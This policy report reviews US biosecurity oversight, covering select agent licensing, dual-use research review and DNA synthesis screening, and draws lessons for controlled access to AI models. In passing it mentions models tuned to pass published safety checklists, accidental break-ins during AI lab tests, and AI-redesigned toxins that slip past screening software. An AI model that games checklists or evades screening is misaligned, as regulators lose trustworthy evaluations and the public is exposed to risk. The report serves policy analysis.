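The program learns about most laboratories when they apply, so it can easily miss one that never does. In December 2022, a city code enforcement officer in Reedley, California, noticed a garden hose coming out of a warehouse that was supposed to be empty. The warehouse held an unlicensed laboratory with about 1,000 mice and many containers of biological material. The company that ran it sold medical test kits.

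When CDC inspected the site in 2023, it found labels for at least 20 potentially infectious agents, including HIV and the malaria parasite, but reported no evidence of select agents. A House committee criticized CDC for relying on the labels and refusing to test the samples. Some containers had no label or had one written in code, and witnesses described a freezer marked "Ebola". Federal prosecutors charged the operator over the test kits and for making false statements to the authorities, but not over the pathogens.

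Reedley exposed two gaps in the program. The program did not learn of the laboratory through an application, and CDC believed the laboratory had no select agents, in which case it did not need to apply. The program's list also covers only the most dangerous agents, which leaves out many other harmful ones. HIV and malaria would be poor weapons, but an unlicensed company could still infect its workers with them.

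In September 2026, CDC and APHIS proposed a form for reporting select agents found outside registered laboratories. According to *Centers for Disease Control and Prevention Proposes Enhanced Reporting*, both registered and unregistered people and organizations would have to report any such agents they find. The form should give officials better information once someone has found an agent, but it does not make anyone responsible for finding unregistered laboratories.

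### What the rules cost researchers

Scientists warned early on that the rules would hold back the research that protects people from these diseases. In surveys from 2004 and 2005, over 20% of select agent researchers said the rules had affected their ability to collaborate, and about 40% had spent research money on security upgrades. Some laboratories may also have destroyed their microbe collections to avoid registering them.

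In a 2010 study in PNAS, Dias and colleagues tested how the laws of 2001 and 2002 affected research. They compared papers on anthrax bacteria and the Ebola virus from before and after the laws, leaving out those the rules would not affect, such as review articles. For comparison, they did the same for *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common bacterium that is not a select agent. They counted papers, authors and collaborations, and used two federal grant databases to estimate how many papers were produced per million dollars.

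The field grew, contrary to the warnings. Researchers published more papers each year, new scientists joined, and more institutions took part. Collaboration with foreign scientists increased for Ebola but fell for some anthrax research. That decline was in work that did not involve live, dangerous bacteria, so the rules on possession may not have caused it. More of the new authors left the field than in the comparison group.

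The clearest negative result was a fall in the number of papers per million dollars:

| Subject | Before 2002 | After 2002 | Increase in cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax bacteria | 17 | 3 | 5.7 times |
| Ebola virus | 14 | 6 | 2.3 times |
| *Klebsiella pneumoniae* | 26 | 17 | 1.5 times |

Papers on the comparison bacterium also became more expensive, although it faced no new security rules. If the same general increase affected all three subjects, the cost per paper would have risen by a further factor of about 3.7 for anthrax and 1.5 for Ebola.

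The study could not separate the laws' effect from other changes, although The Scientist's *Biosecurity laws hobble research* blamed the laws in its headline. Morse points out that the study did not consider what kind of research the money paid for, and that animal studies in high-containment laboratories are especially expensive. Funding also rose sharply after the attacks, and some of it may have gone to new projects that had not yet produced papers. The rules probably made research more expensive, but possibly by much less than these figures suggest.

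The program has also shrunk. At the end of 2012, more than 13,000 people had approval to use select agents, about 50% more than in 2024. The burden of the rules may have driven some of them away, although all three organizations that withdrew in 2024 said they no longer needed the agents.

Morse cites a later survey in which 93.4% of researchers agreed that the government should regulate these agents. Respondents considered the FBI's check the most effective part of the rules, but many worried that an accidental violation could damage their careers.

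### Why the lack of attacks proves little

The program reports that work in regulated laboratories has caused no deaths among laboratory workers and no known illness in the general public since 2003. That is a good safety record, although the statement does not cover workers who became ill and recovered. There has also been no repeat of the anthrax letters, but such attacks were already very rare, so this is weak evidence that the rules prevented another.

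Suppose that, without the rules, an attack as serious as the 2001 anthrax letters would happen once every 25 years on average. If attacks are independent and the rate stays constant, the probability of no such attack in the 23 years since 2003 is e<sup>−23/25</sup>, or about 40%. If the rules cut the rate in half, the probability rises to about 63%. A 23-year period without an attack is therefore only about 1.6 times as likely if the rules halve the rate as it is if they do nothing.

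Nobody knows the real rate, and expert opinion has been a poor guide to it. After the 2001 anthrax letters, officials and commentators warned that another biological attack was only a matter of time, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Governance of Dual-Use Technologies*. They may have overestimated how many people wanted to carry out an attack, or underestimated how hard it would be.

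Attackers can also get some agents outside registered laboratories. In 2013, a Mississippi man mailed letters containing ricin to President Obama and a US senator. Ricin is on the list, but it comes from castor beans, which anyone can buy. Many other select agents occur naturally in the US, and someone with microbiological training could isolate them. The rules are more valuable for smallpox, which no longer exists in nature.

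Records of theft are slightly better evidence, because they concern something the program directly controls. Laboratories reported no thefts from 2004 through 2010, or in 2024. During the earlier period, the program confirmed only one loss in 3,412 transfers, and the FBI concluded that a shipping company had destroyed the package. But a theft could go unnoticed, because an insider could take a drop from a vial, grow more of the microbe elsewhere and leave the inventory unchanged.

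### The program as a model for AI access

In a study for IAPS, Anderson-Samways and Acharya examined what AI regulators could learn from the program. They concluded that it had probably made the US safer and was a good precedent for licensing AI developers. Their evidence included the 10 suspended or revoked registrations and CDC's refusal of 8 of the 20 especially dangerous experiments that laboratories proposed from 2014 through 2021. They also interviewed three former CDC officials, who all considered the registration process effective.

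The refusals are good evidence that the program has prevented some risky work. The interviews are weaker evidence, because people who have spent years running a program are likely to think well of it.

The strongest part of the 2023 study's case is that the rules apply to research as well as to finished products. A laboratory needs approval before it has the pathogen, not when it is ready to sell a vaccine. Most licensing systems begin later, but an AI developer can lose control of a dangerous model before releasing it. The accidental break-ins during tests at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 support the argument, because a license that applied only to public release would not have covered any of them.

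They also argue that government inspectors can learn to oversee a highly technical field, although they acknowledge that AI companies pay much more than the government. Inspections would improve on the present system for permissive variants. Anthropic lets organizations in its Cyber Verification Program attest to many of their own security controls, while the select agent program inspects facilities before granting access.

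Their main objection to using the program as a model is that it regulates only known dangers on a list. A scientist could modify an unlisted pathogen to make it more dangerous, and the list might not cover the result. In 2010, the National Research Council considered whether regulators could instead predict how dangerous a pathogen would be from its genetic sequence, and concluded that this would not be possible for many decades. A reliable method would also help people design dangerous pathogens.

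Anderson-Samways and Acharya see a similar problem with AI models, whose abilities can be hard to predict. They prefer something closer to the Canadian system, which has a list of especially dangerous agents but also requires a license for work with a much wider range of human pathogens. To get a research license, a laboratory must explain how it will control the risks, including those from modified pathogens. For AI, they suggest combining fixed requirements with case-by-case judgment.

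AI models are easier to regulate than pathogens in one respect, because a developer can test a finished model before giving it to customers, while nobody can ethically test a new virus on people to see how contagious it is. AI regulators therefore have less need to predict a variant's abilities from its design. They would still have to account for tests that miss an ability and for developers that train a model to do well on a published checklist. Anderson-Samways and Acharya recommend keeping such checklists secret and updating them often.

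An AI regulator would also have to decide whether to list models, particular variants or training data. Yassif, a biosecurity expert, supports controlling access to human pathogen data that could give new biological models dangerous abilities. Listing a model by name would not be very useful, because Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards. A regulator would need to list the combination of ability and safeguards, and review the listing whenever either changed.

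Other proposals borrow parts of the approach without the full licensing system. *Know Your Scientist* (2026) recommends vetting users of biological AI tools through their institutions, which would not require a new law. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, recommends matching controls to each tool's level of risk, much as Tier 1 does for pathogens. EBRC's *Risk Mitigation for Biological Design Tools* (2025) focuses more on how access controls could slow useful work, such as vaccine development, and argues that the controls should be proportionate to the danger.

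Relying on institutions to vet users would be quicker than building a new federal program. But if the FBI was right about the anthrax letters, the attacker worked for one of the most closely supervised institutions in the field. Institutional vetting would work better with a separate check on each person and monitoring of what they do with the model.

The full select agent system would be a poor fit for cybersecurity. Far more people have a good reason to test software than to work with anthrax, and many of them work alone or for small companies. Speed also matters more in cybersecurity. One laboratory official told Anderson-Samways and Acharya that a researcher was facing a year's wait for registration. A defender who waited that long for Mythos Preview could have lost the whole head start Anthropic meant to provide.

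## Review of dual-use biological research before it begins

The select agent rules mainly control who may have a dangerous pathogen. A second group of US policies covers what scientists plan to do with it. Under these policies, the government can refuse to fund an experiment even if the scientist and laboratory have every approval they need to have the pathogen.

The policies grew out of a dispute over H5N1 bird flu, which occasionally infects people but does not spread easily between them. According to Yandell's *Regulating Dangerous Research*, scientists announced in 2011 that they had made a version that could pass between mammals. Two studies published in 2012 showed that the altered virus could travel through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as a model for human respiratory disease, according to GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026).

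Checking the scientists' backgrounds would not have settled the matter, because the concern was about the work itself. People disagreed about whether it was worth risking an accident to learn which changes could make the virus spread, and about whether journals should publish details that someone could misuse. The researchers voluntarily stopped this work until January 2013, and by then the government had begun to write rules. It has changed them several times since:

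| Policy | Research covered | Trigger | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 policy on dual-use research of concern | Federally funded work with 15 listed agents | One of seven listed types of experiment, with serious potential for misuse | The funding agency |
| 2014 companion policy | The same work, at institutions with federal funding | The same | The institution assesses the risk and the funding agency approves its plan |
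| 2014 funding pause | Work with influenza, SARS and MERS viruses | An expected increase in spread or harm | The government, for all such projects at once |
| 2017 framework (P3CO) | Work the health department may fund | An enhanced pathogen likely to be both highly transmissible and highly virulent | A department group advises and the funding agency decides |
| 2024 policy | Federally funded work in two categories | Listed agents and experiments, or a more dangerous pandemic pathogen | The institution and funding agency, with a department review for the second category |
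| May 2025 order | Federally funded "dangerous gain-of-function" work | A more harmful or more transmissible agent | Funding agencies, which must suspend or end the work |
| July 2026 policy | Federally funded work with any biological agent | One of seven results that could seriously harm society | The policy bans the clearest cases; for possible cases, a new federal body advises and the funding agency decides |

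### Dual-use research of concern

The 2012 policy applied to "dual-use research of concern", meaning life-science research that could reasonably be expected to produce knowledge, products or technology that someone could directly misuse to threaten public health, safety or national security. Much of biology is dual-use to some degree, so a project was assessed against this definition only if it involved both an agent on one list and a type of experiment on another, such as making a pathogen resistant to treatment. All the listed agents were also select agents.

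At first, federal agencies looked for such projects among the research they funded. The 2014 policy made research institutions responsible for the first steps. According to GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2023), researchers identified work that might qualify, their institution assessed the risk and wrote a plan to reduce it, and the funding agency approved the plan.

Institutional review leaves the first decision to people who understand the experiment and can visit the laboratory, but the organization making that decision will also receive the grant if the project goes ahead. OpenAI similarly relies on institutions when it lets approved organizations choose who may use GPT-Rosalind.

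### The funding pause and P3CO

In the fall of 2014, a few months after the accidents with anthrax and smallpox in federal laboratories, the government paused funding for some gain-of-function research. Such research gives an organism a new or stronger trait, and most of it is harmless. The pause applied only to projects expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more transmissible or more likely to cause disease. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of biomedical research, identified 21 such projects.

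During the pause, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a federal advisory committee, studied which experiments needed more oversight. In 2016, it concluded that only a small subset did, those that could produce a pathogen both highly transmissible and highly virulent. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) adopted this test in its 2017 framework, usually called P3CO ("potential pandemic pathogen care and oversight").

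Under P3CO, a funding agency such as NIH looked for proposals that were "reasonably anticipated" to create, transfer or use an enhanced pathogen of this kind. It sent them to a group of experts from across the department, who applied eight criteria. For example, the pathogen had to be a credible source of a future pandemic, the benefits had to justify the risks, and no safer method could answer the question equally well. The group then made a recommendation, which the agency could reject.

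By September 2022, after almost five years, HHS had reviewed only three proposals under P3CO, all on influenza. NIH followed the HHS review group's recommendation on two of them. The group found the third acceptable with extra precautions, but NIH funded only a revised version that used other methods and no longer involved an enhanced pathogen. This is a good result for the review, which seems to have made the project safer instead of simply stopping it.

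### Criticism of P3CO

It is hard to know whether three projects were too few. Few agencies fund this kind of research. CDC told GAO it had received no requests to fund it, and the Food and Drug Administration had never funded any. The 2014 pause affected seven times as many projects, but its criteria did not require a virus to be both highly transmissible and highly virulent, so the two counts are not directly comparable.

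GAO's 2023 audit found that HHS had never explained what "reasonably anticipated" meant, so two officials could disagree about whether to refer the same proposal. HHS therefore could not be sure that it was reviewing every proposal it should. California's SB 53 leaves a similar gap because it does not define "substantially modified".

GAO also recommended that HHS tell the public more about the review, including who took part, what expertise they had and how they applied the criteria. HHS neither agreed nor disagreed, and GAO reported in 2026 that the department had still not acted on these recommendations in December 2025. GAO added that HHS tells other federal bodies how many higher-risk projects it supports and how it reduces their risks, but does not share this information more widely. Some HHS officials told GAO they would support publishing general information about the reviews.

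The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) had shaped the framework with its 2016 advice, but in a draft report in early 2023 it warned that the definition's emphasis on "highly" transmissible and "highly" virulent pathogens could lead officials to overlook some dangerous research (NSABB, 2023). It proposed extending the definition to pathogens that are at least moderately transmissible, according to the Washington Examiner's *Advisers call for greater NIH oversight of pathogens including coronavirus*.

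A test that requires a pathogen to be both highly transmissible and highly deadly can exclude one that is extreme in only one of these ways. COVID-19 made this weakness obvious. It kills a much smaller share of the people it infects than Ebola or smallpox, but it spread so easily that it devastated the world (Zimmer and Mueller, 2022).

### The 2024 policy and the order that replaced it

In May 2024, the White House merged the rules on dual-use research of concern with those on pandemic pathogens. The new policy had two categories. The first still relied on lists of agents and experiments, with a longer list of agents. The second covered any pathogen that an experiment might turn into a pandemic threat, and the pathogen no longer had to be highly virulent, only able to cause moderate or severe disease. Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) reported that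 more studies would need special review, but fewer than under a 2023 proposal.

Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has campaigned for stricter rules since the bird flu dispute, gave the policy an A minus. He told Zimmer and Mueller (2024) that it was clearer and more specific than the old guidance, but he was disappointed that the government would not give the public detailed information about the risky projects.

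On May 5, 2025, the day before the policy was due to take effect, President Trump signed an executive order giving officials 120 days to revise or replace it, so there was almost no time to see how well it worked. The order also dealt with DNA synthesis, and it directed agencies to stop funding dangerous gain-of-function research in the meantime. According to a University of Maine notice, NIH would end support for such work in "countries of concern" and in countries without adequate oversight, and suspend it elsewhere until the new policy was in place.

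Some scientists welcomed the order, but several experts found its wording vague and too broad, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health. They feared it would stop low-risk studies that could be very useful.

### The policy of July 2026

The replacement came on July 20, 2026, more than ten months late. The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, which it defines by results. Research falls under the ban if it aims to do one of the following, does it, or has a substantial risk of doing it:

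- make a biological agent more harmful
- weaken immunity or the effect of a vaccine against it
- make it resistant to treatment or harder to detect
- make it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread
- change which hosts or tissues it can infect
- make a population more susceptible to it
- recreate an eradicated or extinct agent

The work must also be able to cause "significant negative societal consequences", such as more hospital admissions than the health system can handle, or large agricultural losses. The first item includes mirror organisms, which are hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of the molecules that natural life uses.

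These seven results closely follow the seven types of experiment in the 2012 policy. The main differences are that they now apply to every biological agent instead of 15, and that a project that clearly meets the definition is banned, not just reviewed.

#### How a project goes through review

Suppose a university researcher wants to study how tuberculosis bacteria become resistant to a new drug. Before she applies for federal money, she must state in writing whether the project could produce any of the seven results with serious consequences. If she thinks it might, she and a review panel at her university do an initial analysis of the risks and benefits. The panel needs at least five members with relevant expertise and no conflict of interest.

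If the funding agency is interested, the researcher and the panel write a full assessment and a plan for keeping the project out of the banned category. A single federal review body, made up of officials and outside experts, should then make a recommendation within 90 days, or 30 in urgent cases. The funding agency makes the final decision.

If the project goes ahead, the university panel checks at least once a year that the researcher is following the plan. If her work unexpectedly produces something that may meet the definition, she must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. A researcher or university that breaks the rules can lose current funding and become ineligible for federal life-science money for up to five years.

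The process starts with the researcher's judgment of her own project. To discourage careless or false answers, the federal body may audit up to a quarter of the "no" answers each year. Random audits like these would also be useful for checking the security controls that OpenAI's and Anthropic's customers self-attest.

The new process addresses some of GAO's criticisms. The review body must name its members and report publicly each year on its recommendations. The policy also explains that an experiment "has the potential" for a result if experts would expect that result with "a non-trivial likelihood". This excludes results that are possible but highly unlikely.

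The policy does not clearly separate banned research from research that needs review. A project is banned if it poses a "substantial risk" of a dangerous result and needs review if the risk is smaller but non-trivial. The policy gives no probability for either. A footnote adds that officials should weigh potential medical benefits against the harm, so a project's benefits may affect whether it is banned, which makes it harder for researchers to tell before they apply.

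#### Research done on a computer

The policy does not prohibit purely computational research, including using software to design new biological agents, unless the research involves a country, institution or person "of concern". The policy applies once a proposal includes plans to make the designed agent in a laboratory.

This exemption is understandable, since a design on a computer cannot infect anyone, but a biologist could use a permissive variant such as GPT-Rosalind at the design stage without any project review under this policy. The main checks at that stage would be the developer's vetting and monitoring and any supervision by the biologist's employer. The exemption may change, since the White House plans to convene a group of agencies to follow developments where AI and biology meet.

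#### The position in December 2026

The policy is in force, but much of the system for carrying it out does not seem ready. Agencies had until October 18 to set up the review body and until November 17 to give institutions guidance. According to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the 2025 suspension will end only when both are in place. In late November, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of rule changes for its researchers, still showed the flagged projects as paused and included no NIH guidance on the policy. Universities have until mid-January 2027 to set up their panels.

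NIH is also rewriting its general safety rules for laboratories. Its *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes to extend them from work with modified genetic material to work with any biohazard, strengthen universities' biosafety committees, and remove unnecessary administrative requirements for low-risk research. The comment period closed in October, and NIH has not yet adopted the draft.

### Listing agents or judging results

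The most important difference between the 2012 and 2026 policies is the change from a list of agents to a judgment about results. A list is easy to apply, because a researcher can look up her pathogen in a minute and two universities will get the same answer. A list also keeps most biologists out of the review process.

But a list can miss dangerous work on other agents, as the select agent list does. In 2001, researchers modified mousepox and produced a strain that could overcome vaccines and existing immunity, which raised fears that someone could do the same to smallpox. Mousepox was not one of the 15 agents in the later policy, so a similar project would not have needed review under it.

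Adding a pathogen to a list can also do harm. HHS officials told GAO that making the virus behind COVID-19 a select agent would have imposed burdensome reporting and inspection requirements on the clinics and laboratories testing and treating patients. The law lets HHS waive those requirements for only 60 days in an emergency. In November 2021, HHS instead listed certain laboratory-made hybrids of that virus and the original SARS virus, which covered some of the most worrying research without affecting hospitals.

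Judging research by its expected results avoids these problems and can cover a pathogen that nobody has seen before. But someone has to predict the results, and research is often worth doing because they are uncertain. The mousepox researchers did not expect to defeat the vaccine, so a policy based on expected results might have missed their project too. The duty to stop and report unexpected results is therefore an important part of the 2026 policy.

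A broad definition also covers far more people. Research on many common infections, for example, routinely examines drug resistance. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, a summary from ASPR, the HHS preparedness agency, describes the policy as a single clear standard that replaces several complex and subjective ones. However, Lipsitch told Reardon (2026), in *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, that its implementation could range "from too permissive to too restrictive".

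The 2024 policy combined lists for most research with a judgment about likely results for possible pandemic pathogens. This seems a better design because it gave most researchers a clear answer and required difficult predictions only where a mistake would be worst.

### Privately funded research

All of these policies apply mainly through federal funding. A company that receives no federal funds does not need permission under them, even for work that the government refuses to support. The select agent rules apply to it only if it uses a listed pathogen.

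The government has known about this gap since at least 2016, when the NSABB recommended that it consider ways to oversee the most worrying research regardless of who funds it. GAO's 2023 report again found that oversight of private work was limited. It also repeated an earlier recommendation for a single federal body to assess the combined risks from the country's high-containment laboratories, including private ones.

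The 2026 policy narrows the gap by requiring any institution that receives federal life-science money to check all its research against the definitions and to report, once a year, privately funded projects that may meet them. This covers most universities. The policy only "strongly" encourages institutions without federal funding to do the same. It warns that failing to do so could affect their eligibility for federal money later, which gives a company that does not want that money little reason to comply.

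According to the policy, a complete ban would need a new law. GAO describes three bills from early 2025. One would deny federal research grants to institutions that do certain gain-of-function work, and two matching bills would create an independent board to approve federal funding. As GAO describes them, all three work through federal funding, so they would not apply to a company that receives none.

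Review of AI models has a similar gap. Most funding for the strongest models is private, so a rule tied to research grants would not cover them, and the White House's testing program is voluntary. A requirement to review permissive variants before release would need to apply by law to all developers.

### Whether review delays useful research

Many scientists object that these rules hold back work that protects people. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, told Reardon that she thought the 2026 policy was meant to "put a chill" on all infectious disease research. In *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?*, Martonicz (2026) reports infectious disease experts' warning that limits on carefully regulated research could leave the country less prepared for new outbreaks.

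There is good evidence that oversight has delayed research. Two of the three projects that went through P3CO had received their grants in 2013, but the government paused them in 2014 and did not clear them until 2018. Agencies paused 40 projects under the 2025 order, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese news article. About half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Some of the others were antibody studies with no direct connection to a pathogen.

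The losses from the delays are harder to estimate because experts disagree about the value of the research. GAO interviewed eight experts in 2024 and 2025, and seven agreed that gain-of-function research of concern had advanced scientific knowledge, though one of the seven called the progress only incremental. The eight split evenly on whether it had helped produce vaccines and treatments. The literature did not resolve the question either. Of the 11 publications GAO found relevant, seven were commentaries and only two were research articles.

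Supporters of the bird flu studies can point out that the research identified the kinds of mutation that might let H5N1 spread between people. Knowing these mutations helps scientists monitor the virus, which has infected dairy cattle in the US and had caused 41 confirmed human cases linked to dairy herds by December 2025. Critics reply that a mutation found in a laboratory may never appear in nature, and that companies develop vaccines in response to threats that have appeared in nature.

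The evidence of harm is also limited. None of the publications GAO reviewed identified an outbreak or illness that had definitely resulted from this research, although some raised the possibility that COVID-19 began with a laboratory accident. One of the eight experts considered this proven beyond a reasonable doubt, but most did not. The case for review therefore depends mainly on how bad an accident could be.

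The government replies to the scientists that the 2026 policy is "not intended to impede" basic or applied research and does not prohibit the development of vaccines or treatments. The policy also sets a 90-day target for review, which would be a modest delay for a project lasting several years, if the new body can meet it.

The longest delays so far came from stopping research before there was a way to review it. The two influenza projects waited more than three years, mostly while the government worked out the rules. The projects it paused in 2025 have waited about a year and a half for a review body and guidance. The government could have avoided much of the later delay by keeping the 2024 policy in force until its replacement was ready, and by pausing only the projects that might start a pandemic. Half of the paused projects would probably have continued, since a slow-spreading, treatable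 disease like tuberculosis is unlikely to cause a pandemic.

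## Customer screening by DNA synthesis companies

Biologists buy much of their DNA from companies that build it to order. A customer sends a sequence, the string of chemical letters she wants, and the company makes and ships the DNA. Many companies first check both the order and the customer. These checks are the closest precedent for trusted access to AI models, because private businesses decide, one request at a time, whether someone may have something dangerous.

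The checks are necessary because a skilled person may be able to build a virus from ordered DNA without touching a sample covered by the select agent rules. In 2002, scientists at the State University of New York at Stony Brook made infectious poliovirus from synthetic DNA. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) reports that one of them said the study was meant as a warning about terrorists. In 2006, a reporter for The Guardian used an invented company name to order a piece of the smallpox genome for delivery to a house in London. The piece was less than a thousandth of the genome, but his article revealed that many suppliers did not always screen their orders.

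### The two checks

Suppose a vaccine researcher at a university orders an Ebola virus gene from a DNA synthesis company. The company's software compares her sequence with databases of known DNA. Under a common rule called best match, the software flags an order if its sequence resembles that of a regulated pathogen or toxin more closely than anything else.

An expert then reviews the flagged order, because harmless sequences can also trigger a match. Under the shared protocol of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), the main industry group, the expert can accept the order, accept it after further checks on the customer, or reject it.

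The second check concerns the customer. IGSC members ask all customers for their institution and contact details, and compare their names with national databases. Because the researcher wants DNA from a regulated virus, the company would also verify her identity independently and ask how she plans to use the DNA. Warning signs include a project that does not fit the customer's job and an unusual payment method. If the company cannot resolve its concerns, US guidance advises it to contact the FBI.

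A flagged DNA order leads to more questions about the customer, whereas a flagged request to Anthropic's Fable usually goes to a weaker model. DNA companies have time to ask these questions because a few hours of review add little to the time needed to make and ship an order. But they learn little about what a customer does afterwards, while an AI developer can keep monitoring a vetted user.

The IGSC's rules are stricter for DNA from regulated pathogens. Members promise to supply it only to genuine government, university, nonprofit or industrial laboratories. They also sell it to resellers only if the resellers identify the final users and show that they follow the rules. A similar condition would help with OpenAI's concern about customers who reach its models through another company's platform.

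### Voluntary guidance

Five companies founded the IGSC in November 2009. The US government has since issued four sets of rules:

| Rules | Legal force | Shortest sequence covered | What companies should look for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 guidance | Voluntary | 200 letters | DNA from regulated pathogens and toxins |
| 2023 guidance | Voluntary | 50 letters | The same, plus harmful sequences from other organisms |
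| 2024 framework | Condition of federal research funding, but rescinded in May 2025 | 200 letters, then 50 from October 2026 | Harmful genes from regulated agents at first, with others to follow |
| 2026 policy | Condition of federal research funding, fully in force from October 2027 | 50 letters | Sequences on a list that NIST will maintain |

Before issuing the 2010 guidance, HHS considered several suggestions that are also relevant to AI access. It rejected a shared list of approved customers because companies would have to name their customers and constantly update the list. It also declined to give rejected customers a right of appeal, since companies can already refuse orders for many reasons. Anthropic's verification program has no outside appeal either.

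HHS made it easier to vet customers without an institutional affiliation. A company could use references to check who a customer was and whether their project was legitimate. AI developers could similarly use references to vet the freelance security testers that Anthropic now excludes from its Red Team tier.

Companies also asked the government for a database of dangerous sequences, but in 2010 HHS considered this technically infeasible. When the idea came up again for the 2023 guidance, some commenters warned that a public database could help people cause harm. SecureDNA, a free screening system that began at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), addresses this by encrypting both the database and the orders. This also protects customers, whose orders may reveal commercial secrets.

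In 2023, HHS extended its guidance from double-stranded DNA to other forms of DNA and to RNA. It also added advice for customers, resellers and manufacturers of benchtop synthesizers, which laboratories use to make their own DNA. HHS asked customers to say when an order contained a dangerous sequence and to provide evidence of their purpose in advance. This should save honest researchers some time, but companies must still find the dangerous orders that customers don't declare.

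### A test of 38 suppliers

In 2023, a team led by MIT biologist Kevin Esvelt tested how well the checks worked. In *Safety, Security, and Independent Oversight of Research in the Life Sciences* (2024), Esvelt told a Senate committee that, with the FBI's approval, his team had ordered DNA fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 companies. The virus killed more than 50 million people and is a select agent. The team had lightly disguised the orders, according to a report published by the University of Nebraska Medical Center.

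Of the 38 companies tested, 36 supplied the DNA. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) notes that 12 of the 13 IGSC members tested supplied it, so members did no better than the rest.

The IGSC called the study misleading, saying that the companies knew the orders came from people connected with prominent MIT laboratories and that its members had screened both the sequences and the customer correctly. Zakaria and colleagues instead describe the customer as a fictitious organization with no laboratory. These accounts are hard to reconcile. If a company noticed the dangerous sequence and shipped it to a laboratory it had good reason to trust, it followed the protocol as intended, but if it never noticed the sequence, it would probably have shipped it to anyone.

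The number of companies that supplied the DNA does not show how many fell into each group. The test is good evidence that a customer who appeared respectable could get the DNA from almost any supplier, but weaker evidence about what would happen to a suspicious stranger. A better test would be to place the same order as several customers with different credentials and record whether each company flagged it. Testers could examine an AI developer's vetting in the same way.

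Interviews with companies also suggest that screening was uneven. For *Screening State of Play*, Kane and Parker (2024) interviewed 18 companies about their practices. The companies treated every order as potentially dangerous until they had checked it, but their methods and the sensitivity of their screening varied. Kane and Parker attributed this variation to a lack of standardized oversight.

### AI-designed proteins and the Microsoft study

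Screening software compares each order with known sequences, so it may miss a dangerous sequence that looks unfamiliar. Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* recounts that in the fall of 2023 Eric Horvitz, a senior scientist at the company, began to worry that freely available AI tools could redesign toxins so that the software would miss them. He and colleagues from Microsoft, DNA suppliers and screening organizations then tested whether this was possible.

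*Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025), published in Science, showed that existing tools could not reliably detect the redesigned sequences. The team developed software patches, and in a second attempt the updated screening flagged all but 3% of the dangerous orders, according to Epstein and colleagues. Detection improved most for redesigned proteins that were more likely to work like the originals.

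The repair was probably easier because the people who found the weakness worked with those who could fix it. By contrast, Anthropic's Project Glasswing had to report its findings to hundreds of software projects, many run by volunteers. The team that fixed the screening weakness also had almost two years to deploy patches before it published the paper in October 2025.

However, suppliers may not all catch 97% of such orders, the rate found in one study, because they use different tools and some may not have installed the patches. Zakaria and colleagues report that in later tests of updated software, performance still varied between tools. As design tools improve, suppliers will need to repeat these tests, just as AI developers need to retest their classifiers.

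#### Who can see the sensitive data

Publishing the data posed a dual-use problem. Other scientists needed the data to check the results and improve screening, but someone could also use it to evade screening. The researchers therefore gave the sensitive material to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit in Geneva. IBBIS checks applicants and grants access by tier, so a person who needs only the less sensitive material does not receive the rest.

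This arrangement leaves the decision to IBBIS, which does not earn money from wider access, unlike OpenAI or Anthropic when they approve a customer. IBBIS is not entirely independent of the study, since its staff took part in the research. It also has less control after approval than an AI developer, because it cannot take back a file it has shared.

IBBIS does not appear to have published how many requests it has handled, how many it has refused or how long its reviews take. Anyone designing a similar system for AI could use those figures to judge whether a small nonprofit can vet applicants quickly without approving nearly all of them.

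### The cost of being careful

Companies flag about 5% of synthetic DNA orders, and reviewing one can take several hours, according to *Practical Questions for Securing Nucleic Acid Synthesis*. If a company received 10,000 orders a month and each flagged order took three hours to review, it would need 1,500 hours of expert work a month, or roughly ten full-time employees, that a competitor without screening would not need.

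*Safety by design* points out that DNA has become much cheaper to make while screening has not become cheaper to perform, so screening is now a larger share of the cost of an order. A company that screens carelessly can therefore charge less, deliver faster and ask customers fewer questions. It may attract honest researchers in a hurry as well as customers whose orders would worry a more careful supplier. A careful company pays for screening that benefits everyone, but the customers it turns away can still try a careless one.

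In 2009, two of the largest manufacturers, GeneArt and DNA2.0, came close to weakening the industry's standards. They proposed an automated check against a list of dangerous sequences that they would keep updating, with no human review. This would have been faster and cheaper than many companies' methods, but less thorough. After criticism, they withdrew the proposal within months and later helped found the IGSC, whose protocol requires human review. Concern about reputation can therefore overcome the pressure to cut costs, at least among large companies that people are watching.

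AI developers face similar pressure, because a developer with weaker safeguards could attract users who are tired of interruptions even if its models are no better in other ways.

Free software can reduce the cost of screening. IBBIS offers the Common Mechanism for free, and SecureDNA is designed to run automatically with few false positives. These tools should be most useful to small companies, which have less money to spend on compliance. But a company still needs someone to investigate the customer when the software finds a real match.

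#### How much of the market screens

Screening looks much more common when measured by market share than by number of companies. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* reports that the IGSC's 36 member companies together make up about 80% of the global market. IBBIS has counted more than 700 suppliers worldwide and could publicly identify screening at only 69 of them, or about 10%.

Both figures can be right, because a few large companies sell most of the DNA. The second may be too low, since some companies may screen without saying so publicly. Market share is a good measure of how many ordinary orders are screened, but the number of suppliers that do not screen matters more for a determined attacker, who needs to find only one.

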